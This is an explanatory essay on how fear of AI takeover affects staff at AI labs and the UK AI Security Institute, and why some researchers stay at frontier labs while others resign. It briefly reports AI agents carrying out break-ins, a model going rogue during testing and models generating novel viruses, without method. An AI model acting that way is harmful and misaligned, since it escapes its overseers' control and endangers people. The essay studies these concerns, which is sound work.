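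Even if Autor is right, an individual worker may have good reason to be afraid. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that the short run, in which workers struggle to adjust to a new technology, "can be a lifetime". Governments could prevent the worst outcome by sharing the gains. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Sun that whether AI creates a permanent underclass is "basically a societal choice". An engineer who doesn't trust politicians to make that choice may still want her own savings.

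The same fear leads other people to oppose AI. An engineer with the right skills can protect herself by joining a lab, but most people can't, and the best they can do is try to slow the technology down. Sun reports new proposals across the United States to ban self-driving cars, some uses of chatbots and the construction of data centres.

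## What does the fear do to the people who have it?

Several staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have taken sick leave because of stress, the Financial Times (FT) reported on 22 September 2026. This is among the most striking evidence that work on dangerous AI can harm the people who do it. It is much harder to show that fear of an AI takeover is the cause, because these staff also face tight deadlines, and people in other demanding jobs burn out without that fear.

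### The Financial Times report

According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the Financial Times (FT) found low morale and burnout at AISI, and some staff were receiving counselling. Four people who spoke to the FT blamed a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast AI is spreading and improving, according to 이 (2026) in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”*, an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

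A former AISI researcher told the FT that people working on cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks had been especially shaken. Models had begun to find flaws in code that people had missed and to generate viruses that do not occur in nature. The researcher found something reckless in how companies release the technology, and described a constant worry about whether anything could stop it.

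Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar worries to the FT. One DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission, and that many people were quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health. The employee described a sense of losing control and of building something truly harmful, but also mentioned that Google staff had protested in April against the Pentagon's use of AI models for classified military work.

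Much of this is not fear of a takeover. An employee who objects to military contracts is worried about misuse, and so, perhaps, is a tester who worries about engineered viruses. In Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a former AISI employee also blames the atmosphere at work, saying that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. If so, fear of AI could harm even employees who don't share it, since a manager who thinks humanity's fate is at stake may find it hard to accept that somebody wants a weekend off.

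The case of Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI this year, shows how easily fear and overwork are confused. SBS's account of the FT report mentions him alongside researchers who quit over safety, and reports him saying that building something extremely intelligent comes at a price. But in his own post, which Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’* reproduces, he wrote that "the intensive work came with a price" and that he was proud of what he had helped to create.

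Pham had also written in February that he could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted the remark among warnings from inside the industry. Pham went on to ask what would be left for humans to do once AI became "overly good", which sounds more like a worry about work and purpose than about extinction.

The FT report is good evidence that some people in these organisations are suffering, but it can't show how many. It relies on people who were willing to talk to a journalist, and "several" staff could mean three or fifteen. Most large employers have somebody off sick with stress. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports Coxon's claim on the BBC that his former colleagues at Anthropic are frightened, but that claim can't show how many are either.

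### Burnout without a takeover

People who worked on the harms of AI were burning out before ChatGPT existed. MIT Technology Review's *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (2022) describes teams that dealt with problems such as hate speech and racist or sexist AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, began to have regular breakdowns and took medical leave. Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, described a feeling that if she took a vacation, "something really bad is going to happen".

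Some people who fear extinction describe their own work in very similar terms, but these teams had other reasons to feel that way. Their employers expected them to fix large social problems without enough support, and strangers attacked them online.

Anyone who blames fear of a takeover for exhaustion at the frontier labs would first have to show that staff there are worse off than other tech workers, many of whom are also unhappy. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 30,903 developers, a third were unhappy at work and only 22% were happy, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026) reports record burnout among tech workers, though its survey is only in its second year.

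### What therapists hear

Annie Wright, a psychotherapist in the San Francisco Bay Area who mainly sees tech employees, says her clients have moved beyond burnout to deeper fears. But these fears are about identity and job security, not AI takeover. According to Entrepreneur, they wonder who they will be if AI automates their work and whether they will be next to lose their jobs.

Some researchers have proposed the name AI replacement dysfunction (AIRD) for symptoms that may come from constant fear of losing one's job to AI. Raconteur's *Living under the threat of an AI-related job carnage* lists anxiety, insomnia, paranoia and a loss of identity among them. People can have these symptoms without expecting AI to take over the world.

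People can worry about AI without being ill. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who reported anxiety about AI and felt a persistent unease, but had no panic attacks or clinical anxiety.

A more relevant account comes from a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They spoke to Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. By her account, some clients feel a high when they first take the risks seriously, because they have discovered something important and have a chance to help. Later they may live in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down. Over the years some burn out, or alternate between frantic work and collapse. Others conclude that humanity is doomed and that nothing they do matters.

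Therapists see only the people who seek help, so we can't tell from their accounts how many people go through these stages. But the accounts do suggest that the fear can feel exciting at first, which may be one reason people who find the subject frightening are drawn to work on it.

### A survey of people who work on global risks

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They chose from a list of psychological difficulties connected with their work, and the median respondent chose six. Greenberg gave these figures in his interview with Rodriguez in June 2026:

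| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work or setting boundaries | 68% |
| Feeling like an imposter | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry around work | 54% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Fear of death, for oneself or others | 22% |

Most of these difficulties are common in demanding jobs. Fear of death, the item closest to a fear of extinction, is at the bottom of the table, and only about 9% of people mentioned it when they described their challenges in their own words. The 54% who reported anxiety may have been worried about human extinction, work deadlines or both.

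But the belief that everyone might die can also make ordinary problems worse. One respondent said that because the need in the world is practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Unlike an accountant, who can usually tell when she has finished a tax return, a researcher who thinks her work might save humanity has no obvious point at which to stop. She could feel guilty and exhausted without being especially afraid.

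The survey is too small for precise estimates. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. With 80 respondents, chance could move a figure near 50% by about 11 percentage points in either direction. People who were struggling may have been more willing to take part, while those who had already left the field because of stress were probably harder to reach. Some respondents worked on animal welfare and may have had nothing to do with AI.

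About 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of these difficulties. For comparison, in a survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The questions were different, so the figures don't show that postdocs are worse off, but they do suggest that long hours and insecure jobs could explain much of the distress. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships that last only a few months and then have to compete for the next position, much as young academics do. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a fair amount of burnout during a summer at Constellation, a workplace that people from many AI safety organisations share.

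Greenberg found that very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez refers to two questionnaires behind this finding. If researchers had already validated them against other measures, such as clinical diagnoses, Greenberg's work is the closest thing to a clinical study of people who work on AI risk. But a small, self-selected sample from several causes can't establish how common these disorders are among AI safety researchers, and it is even weaker evidence about engineers at frontier labs. No published study appears to use a validated questionnaire to measure the prevalence of existential-risk anxiety in either group.

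### Children, savings and careers

Rodriguez says that some people in her field have to decide whether to have children soon, later or not at all, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. So a researcher might put off having a child because she is hopeful about what her work can achieve, even if she doesn't expect the child to die in a catastrophe.

Fear of AI can also lead some people to save more and others less. The tech workers Jasmine Sun met in San Francisco want to build wealth quickly, before AI takes their jobs. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around.

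Others change careers. When Pham left OpenAI, he said he would take his family to Vietnam, try something new and look for a cure for his condition. Such stories show that some people reorganise their lives, but there seem to be no figures on whether AI workers have fewer children, save differently or leave their jobs more often than similar professionals. Motives are also hard to separate, since a 28-year-old engineer in San Francisco might delay having children because of AI, the price of housing or the lack of a partner.

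### Waiting for a disaster

Psychologists use the term anticipatory anxiety for distress about a harm that has not happened yet. Uncertainty can make it worse. In an experiment published in 2016 by Archy de Berker and colleagues at University College London, 45 volunteers turned over rocks in a computer game and received a painful electric shock on the hand if there was a snake underneath. They were most stressed when the chance of a snake was 50%, and less stressed when they knew a shock was coming.

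If people react to AI in the same way, a researcher with a p(doom) of 50% might be more anxious than one with a p(doom) of 95%. But the volunteers found out what was under the rock within seconds. A person who fears an AI takeover could wait decades to find out if it will happen, and a short experiment can't reproduce that.

Greenberg has an explanation for why years of exposure may fail to cure a fear. A friend of his flies regularly but remains terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns from each safe landing only that flying is safe if he checks the weather carefully. Greenberg thinks people who compulsively read AI news may keep their anxiety going in a similar way.

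Rodriguez points out that flying is fairly safe, while existential risks may not be. But she thinks following every new development in AI makes nobody safer. Greenberg advises choosing a few trusted news sources and ignoring the rest. This is sensible, but the example of one nervous flyer isn't evidence about AI workers.

### Terror management

Terror management theory might explain why a person who fears extinction would devote herself to her work. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed the theory in the 1980s. They proposed that people manage their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that give their lives a sense of lasting importance. An AI researcher who often thinks about extinction might therefore cling more tightly to the belief that her lab is saving the world.

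Rodriguez recognises part of this in herself. She says her guilt about resting is related to feeling that she might be one of a few people who can make a difference, which she calls "a bit of a saviour complex". But someone could have this feeling because it is flattering, without any hidden fear of death.

The theory has also lost much of its experimental support. Many small studies found that people who had just thought about their own death, usually by writing about it, defended their own group and beliefs more strongly than people who had thought about something else. But in Many Labs 4, published in 2022, teams at 17 laboratories repeated a classic experiment, testing 1,550 participants in total, and could not reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. Some defenders replied that the effect reappears when the analysis includes only the advised laboratories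 and leaves out the smallest samples.

Only 22% of Greenberg's respondents chose fear of death, but this would not trouble supporters of the theory, who think people push this fear out of their minds. That makes the theory hard to test with a survey, and for now it is a weak basis for explaining why anybody works at an AI lab.

### A sense of control

Another theory gives a simpler reason why fear might lead to work. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain how people respond to frightening warnings. According to the model, people first judge how serious a danger is and how likely it is to affect them, and they ignore the warning if they don't feel threatened. Those who do feel threatened consider whether any action would help and whether they could take it. They try to reduce the danger if they think they can. Otherwise, they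 try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or denying the danger.

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published an analysis of experiments on frightening messages, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages changed people's attitudes and behaviour, and they worked better when they also assured people that they could do something about the danger. The team found no conditions under which the messages backfired. These results support Witte's claim that a sense of control encourages action, but give less support to her claim that fear without control leads people to do the opposite.

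The findings of these experiments may also not apply to fear of AI. Many of the experiments were about health risks that people can reduce themselves, for example by giving up cigarettes. An AI researcher can't remove the risk of a takeover by changing her own habits, and her colleagues may disagree about whether her work makes a takeover more or less likely.

The model nevertheless suggests that some frightened people may go to work on AI because building it, or trying to make it safe, relieves their fear by giving them a sense of control. If this is right, a researcher's fear should fall after she starts such a job, and it should fall most if she comes to believe she can influence what happens. It should rise again if she loses this belief, for instance because her managers ignore a test showing that an AI model is dangerous, even if she already expected that result.

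Some evidence from Greenberg's survey fits the conjecture. Rodriguez reports that some respondents became less anxious once they began concrete work on the problem, because acting was easier to bear than passive dread. A couple of people complained that the survey gave them no way to say the work had improved their mental health. However, these are recollections, and the survey did not measure respondents' anxiety before and after they started.

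The workers who remain in a field may also seem calmer because the most distressed have left. Suppose 40 of 100 employees are very anxious, and within a year half of them leave but only a tenth of the others do. Then 20 of the remaining 74 employees are very anxious, so the share has fallen from 40% to 27% even though nobody has become calmer.

Even if work relieves fear, it may not do so by giving people a sense of control. Greenberg mentions behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients return to activities they used to enjoy, such as seeing friends. Patients can feel better without solving the problem that made them despair. A frightened programmer might likewise benefit from any absorbing job with pleasant colleagues, whether at a bank or an AI lab.

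The AISI staff don't fit the simplest version of the conjecture, because they work directly on safety and several of them still became ill. They may have felt that they had little control, like the DeepMind employee who thought the task impossible. But if we assume that every calm worker feels in control and every anxious one does not, the conjecture will fit any case. Researchers would have to measure workers' sense of control separately from their anxiety.

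A fellowship with more good applicants than places would allow a better test. The organisers could fill some places by lottery from a shortlist, and researchers could ask everyone on it about their fear, their sense of control and their p(doom) before the draw and six months later. If the winners became calmer than the losers, the fellowship would probably be the cause. The researchers could also check whether fear fell most among people who felt more in control, and whether losers who had found other absorbing jobs felt just as much relief. They would need a separate study of capabilities researchers, because making AI more powerful may not feel like controlling the danger.

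### The comparison with climate anxiety

Climate anxiety is a useful comparison because it also concerns a danger that no individual can remove, and psychologists have studied it much more. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Nearly four in ten were hesitant to have children. Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia had published a climate anxiety scale the year before, so researchers can compare its effects across groups, which they cannot yet do for fear of AI.

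Sarah Schwartz and colleagues used such a measure in a study of 284 students in the United States, published in 2022. Students whose anxiety about the climate interfered more with their thoughts and feelings tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with others, but not among those who made individual efforts to live more sustainably.

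This pattern fits the idea that acting with others protects people from despair. But the study measured everyone only once, so perhaps students who were less depressed had more energy for campaigning. The company of other campaigners may also have helped students more than any sense of control did.

The comparison with climate activists works better for some AI workers than for others. Someone who campaigns for a pause or looks for ways to make AI safe resembles a climate activist because she is trying to reduce the danger. Someone who trains a more powerful model so that a careless rival won't get there first is more like an engineer who joins an oil company to make sure it drills carefully. Research on activists provides little evidence about whether that kind of work would make someone feel calmer.

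### Anxiety is not evidence of danger

The distress of AI workers neither confirms nor refutes the risk of a takeover. If an AISI tester can't sleep after seeing a model do something dangerous, only the test result is evidence about the model, and the tester's anxiety is no reason to dismiss it.

Greenberg recalls that many people in the early 1960s feared nuclear weapons would destroy the world, and thinks they had good reason to. The world's survival does not prove their fear was unreasonable, because an unlikely disaster is still worth fearing if it would be bad enough.

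Emotions can also distort a person's judgement of the risk in either direction. Someone who reads alarming news all day may overestimate the danger because examples of it come easily to mind. If work gives people a comforting sense of control, that same feeling may lead a researcher at a frontier lab to underestimate the danger.

A person can reduce her fear without changing her mind about the risk. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she was drawn to the idea that constant fear was the correct response to a danger this large. When he asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she said she would turn it way down, though not to zero. She didn't say she had become more optimistic about AI.

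Distress could still make the danger worse if it keeps people from doing their jobs. About 52% of Greenberg's respondents said their difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Kommersant points out that testing frontier models depends on people who can spot dangerous behaviour that automated checks miss. If experienced testers are off sick while companies keep to their release schedules, such behaviour is more likely to go unnoticed.

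## Why do some keep building what they fear while others leave?

The journalist Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that if she thought her work had a very high chance of displacing millions of jobs, and maybe a 10% chance of killing everybody, she probably wouldn't do it. She said such beliefs are not uncommon among researchers at the frontier labs, so she asks them why they continue.

### What researchers tell Jasmine Sun

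Sun interviews researchers, both friends and strangers, about their broad views on AI. The conversations are one-on-one, off the record and about an hour long. One of her questions is what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost everyone has said they have no idea, because they don't think there will be many jobs left.

People probably speak more frankly off the record, but then nobody can check what they said. Sun has not said how many lab researchers she interviewed. In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026), she mentions more than 50 interviews for her New York Times essay on the permanent underclass, but some of these were with economists and policy experts.

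Sun thinks the most common reason researchers keep building AI is hope. They admit the risks, but they expect AI to cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from jobs they dislike. Many also believe that someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, an attitude Sun sums up as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Some add that they can make the technology safer from the inside and may as well secure a financial stake in the future while there.

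One person can hold all of these views, which makes it hard to tell which one keeps her in the job. An engineer who mentions cures for cancer, careless rivals and her shares might stay even if two of those reasons stopped mattering to her.

Sun has also met a few influential people who don't mind whether humans stay in control. One told her at a conference that he worried the "monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AGI. If he meant it, his support for AI is easy to explain, because he doesn't fear a takeover. Sun accepts that some of this talk is posturing and doesn't think the view is common inside the labs.

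"Doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, but Sun says this applies mainly to start-ups and their investors. It is less true at the frontier labs, where many people hold such views and warnings from pioneers like Geoffrey Hinton have given safety research some prestige. She thinks the label discourages impressionable young people from careers in safety. If she is right, the label may explain why some people never take up safety work, but it does little to explain why frightened researchers stay at labs where their colleagues share their fear.

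### Eight people who left

On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, some left because they feared the technology would escape control, others because they objected to military work, and some because they thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Huxiu's writer concludes that the former employees knew about the danger when they joined, but came to trust the companies and their leaders less.

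Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. He told the magazine that the two companies justify themselves differently. OpenAI emphasises AI's enormous benefits, which gives it a reason to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic emphasises the risks and needs a story in which OpenAI and China are too irresponsible to be allowed to win. Both conclude that they should build more powerful AI.

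Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, often heard colleagues argue that they should first accumulate power and credibility, then use them to do good, for example by supporting sensible regulation. But gaining that power meant advancing the technology they considered dangerous. As long as rivals keep developing it, a company can always say that it is too early to use its power for good.

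These recollections come from people who quit, who may now think less of their old employers. But Wu and Kokotajlo offer an account of how people who stay think, which we can compare with other explanations.

### Belief and self-persuasion

A researcher may stay because she has examined the "better us than them" argument and accepts it. If so, her choices should depend on its premises. She should support a halt that binds every lab, and she should leave if she learns that her employer is no more careful than its rivals.

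Some staff seem to want a collective halt. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, AI workers urged top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. If rivals really stopped, the response would reveal more about why people build AI than these appeals do. An engineer who builds it only because rivals do should then want to stop too, while someone who does it for the money or the excitement would look for a new reason to continue.

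Other researchers may accept that AI could kill everyone without feeling the danger. Coxon said this of many people at OpenAI, and had been in a similar position himself. When he started there in 2023, his work felt much like any other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to somebody else. He became frightened when he considered what the next models would be able to do.

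If this detachment keeps people in their jobs, a vivid experience should affect them more than a good argument. Hours before Coxon posted his resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He wrote this shortly after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, but the break-ins were also new evidence, so they could have changed the mind of someone who had always taken the danger seriously. A fairer test would be to take staff step by step through an incident they already knew about. If they changed their plans but not their p(doom), detachment had probably helped keep them there.

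Detachment is a less plausible explanation at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who still leads a team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Senior staff usually have the most information about the models, the most influence and the most shares.

People can also change their beliefs to fit their jobs. In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel an unpleasant tension, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct, and try to reduce it. In a 1959 experiment, he and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a tedious task had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Festinger argued that $20 was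 a good enough reason to lie, while the students paid $1 had to persuade themselves that they hadn't really lied.

Cognitive dissonance theory implies that an AI engineer who earns millions should feel less pressure to change her beliefs than a modestly paid colleague, because her pay is an obvious reason for doing work that troubles her. But the theory's experimental support is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a study at 39 laboratories with nearly 5,000 participants, some of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, those who were free to refuse should have changed their minds more than those who were not, but the team found no significant difference.

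A lab researcher could most simply reduce the tension by lowering her p(doom). Marks's remark is some evidence against this explanation, since senior staff have had the most time to reassure themselves. But Anthropic's early recruits may have been unusually worried when they joined. A researcher could also keep her p(doom) but come to think worse of her lab's rivals. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that at Anthropic there was perhaps "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead.

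Researchers could test this by asking job applicants how careful they think each lab is, then asking again a year later. New employees at Anthropic would learn a lot about Anthropic but not necessarily much about OpenAI. If their opinion of OpenAI fell further than the opinion of similar applicants who didn't get the job, self-justification would be a likely cause.

### "Someone else would do it"

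Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, studied how people violate their own moral standards without feeling guilty. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways people do it. For example, they can tell themselves that harmful conduct serves a worthy purpose, compare it with something worse, or hold somebody else responsible. Unlike someone who reduces dissonance by changing her mind about the danger, a morally disengaged researcher can still think that AI may well kill everyone, as long as she believes that it wouldn't be her doing.

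Examples are easy to find in what AI workers say. The story that Wu heard at Anthropic compares the company with worse ones, and Kokotajlo's colleagues appealed to the good they would do later. But these can also be good reasons. If OpenAI really is more dangerous than Anthropic, saying so isn't an evasion. Bandura's theory can explain how people live with doing wrong, but it can't show that these AI workers are among them.

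One sign that people are using an argument as an excuse is that they reject it when others use it. Suppose an Anthropic engineer thinks her work is harmless because AI is coming anyway. By the same reasoning, an engineer at xAI does no harm either. If she condemns him for his work, she must think Anthropic is safer, and we can ask whether she has tried to find out if that is true.

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Calling it an excuse suggests he did not find it wholly convincing. It is partly true, since other researchers were also working on neural networks. But Hinton kept working on them for decades while most of the field thought they were a dead end, so without him the technology might have arrived years later.

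The excuse is even weaker for a star researcher today. Sun says labs offer pay packages of around $100 million to poach each other's people because so few can do the work. A company would hardly pay that much if the next candidate were nearly as good. The excuse is much closer to the truth for an engineer who is one of thousands. If people who are hard to replace use it as often as those who are easy to replace, they are probably using it for comfort and have not thought about their actual influence.

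### Money, curiosity and loyalty

If money keeps frightened people at a lab, more of them should resign just after their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, than just before. Neither belief in the company's mission nor interest in the work would produce that pattern. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

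A stock market listing, such as the one Anthropic planned for autumn 2026, is another way to test whether money keeps worried employees in their jobs. Companies usually forbid staff to sell shares for some months after a listing. If many people resign once they can sell, some will be leaving because they are rich enough to stop working. But if worried employees leave at a much higher rate than colleagues who aren't worried, money had probably kept them there.

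Pay also affects people who have not yet joined a lab. A friend of Sun's who is doing an AI doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early to work at the labs. They might have done so for the salary, the shares or the chance to work on the best models.

Scientific curiosity can be as strong a motive as money. At a meeting in London in 2015, Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Nick Bostrom asked him why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker. He was talking about misuse, not a takeover, which he then thought was a long way off.

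Researchers motivated by curiosity would likely go wherever the experiments are most interesting, even if another lab is more careful, and lose interest if AI takes over the enjoyable parts of their work. Coxon imagines a time when a human researcher only has to tell a model to do good research and let it work. If many researchers then left, although the danger and the pay had not changed, that would be good evidence that curiosity had kept them there.

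Loyalty is harder to separate from the other motives. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. This looks like strong loyalty, but employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot if the company collapsed.

Coxon says staff at Anthropic call themselves ants and readily move to jobs that are less prestigious and interest them less if the company's mission seems to require it. Neither curiosity nor ambition explains this very well. He also says people there can discuss catastrophe politely. One person can tell another that he thinks they are about to destroy the world, and then both hang up the video call and go back to work.

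Loyal employees who lose faith in their company will probably complain internally before they leave, and they will tend to leave with their friends. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. But people on the same team see the same problems, so they could have decided to leave separately.

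### Six resignations

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He feared AI and wanted to speak about its dangers without having to consider how this would affect Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Until recently he had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this. He also felt he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

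Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He had tried to change the company from within. In the New York Magazine interviews, he recalls that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. OpenAI made him choose between signing a promise not to criticise it and risking the shares he had already earned. He refused to sign but kept the shares in the end.

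Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a month later. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its Superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and the company was not investing enough in controlling future systems. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, another frontier lab, to continue the same kind of research.

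Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and planned to write and study poetry. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes his statement that "the world is in peril". His letter attributed the peril to a whole series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that he and his colleagues faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter's concerns are much broader than an AI takeover, which people often cite as his reason for leaving.

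Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, so his job was to make models more capable. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In his post, quoted at length in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat on Slack. He argued that a company would need extraordinary confidence that no better course was available to rush through alignment in this way.

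A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the following year helped Coxon decide. He had expected all of society to take superintelligence seriously as it came closer. Instead, by his account, some people in the discussion no longer counted on governments to regulate AI in time, let alone to cooperate internationally. He knew he didn't want to take part and would probably tell the public, but he had no idea what to do after that.

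Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which suggests that he was not acting for money. He could afford to lose them more easily than someone with no other assets, since he still has shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

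X had counted over 115 million views of the post by the time Axios published its interview. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Hinton's departure in 2023, when most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon did not explain what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon did ask lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", but he did not say what those conditions should be.

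David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but that this was no longer good enough. He pointed to its failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wants labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it was tightening security and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

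Robinson complained mostly about haste. He and his colleagues were so busy with each launch that they had little time to consider fundamental changes. Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 20 updates to OpenAI's models in a single year.

Some resignations had little to do with a takeover and shouldn't be counted as evidence that people fear one. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because she thought advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate its users. Alex Turner, who studied alignment at Google DeepMind, left in the summer after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before leaving, he rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026).

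### Do the leavers fear more or trust less?

Coxon's former colleagues, who still worked at Anthropic, discussed his post in a group chat. One wrote, "It's what we've all been saying." Evan Hubinger, who also stayed, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, but he also wrote that the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low.

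The estimates that leavers and stayers give overlap a great deal:

| Person | What they did | Fear they have expressed | View of the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, 2023 | p(doom) of 10% to 20% | Had acted responsibly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, 2024 | 70% chance of catastrophic harm or worse, given in 2024 | Would not behave responsibly near AGI |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic, 2026 | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Not yet cutting corners, but locked in a race |
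| Evan Hubinger | Stayed at Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade | Trying its best, without a plan |
| Marcus Williams | Was at OpenAI when he gave his estimate | 70%, reportedly, without regulation or a slowdown | None reported |

Leike's case comes closest to separating the effect of fear from that of trust. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in less than two weeks and kept working on the same problem, so his fear of superintelligence probably did not change much. He probably would not have joined another frontier lab if he had left OpenAI only out of fear. He objected to OpenAI's priorities and evidently expected better of Anthropic.

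Paul Christiano joined OpenAI the same month Coxon left the industry. Both thought the danger was urgent, but they disagreed about whether a person could do any good inside a lab.

A hypothetical example shows why greater fear need not make people leave. Two researchers each think there is a 20% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. One thinks her presence at the lab reduces this risk by one part in 100,000, which would save 16,000 lives on average. The other thinks her presence increases it by the same amount. If both raise their estimate to 40%, the average number of lives saved or lost rises to 32,000, which doubles both the first researcher's reason to stay and the second's reason to leave.

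However, employees could trust their managers completely and still leave because they doubt the company's strategy or fear the pressures on the whole industry. Coxon doubted Anthropic's strategy because it required the company to win a race and solve alignment in a hurry, but he didn't accuse its leaders of dishonesty or carelessness. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in 2024, had a similar complaint about the whole industry. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and described a "really bad equilibrium" in which even a lab that wants to be responsible has to speed up because others can cut corners.

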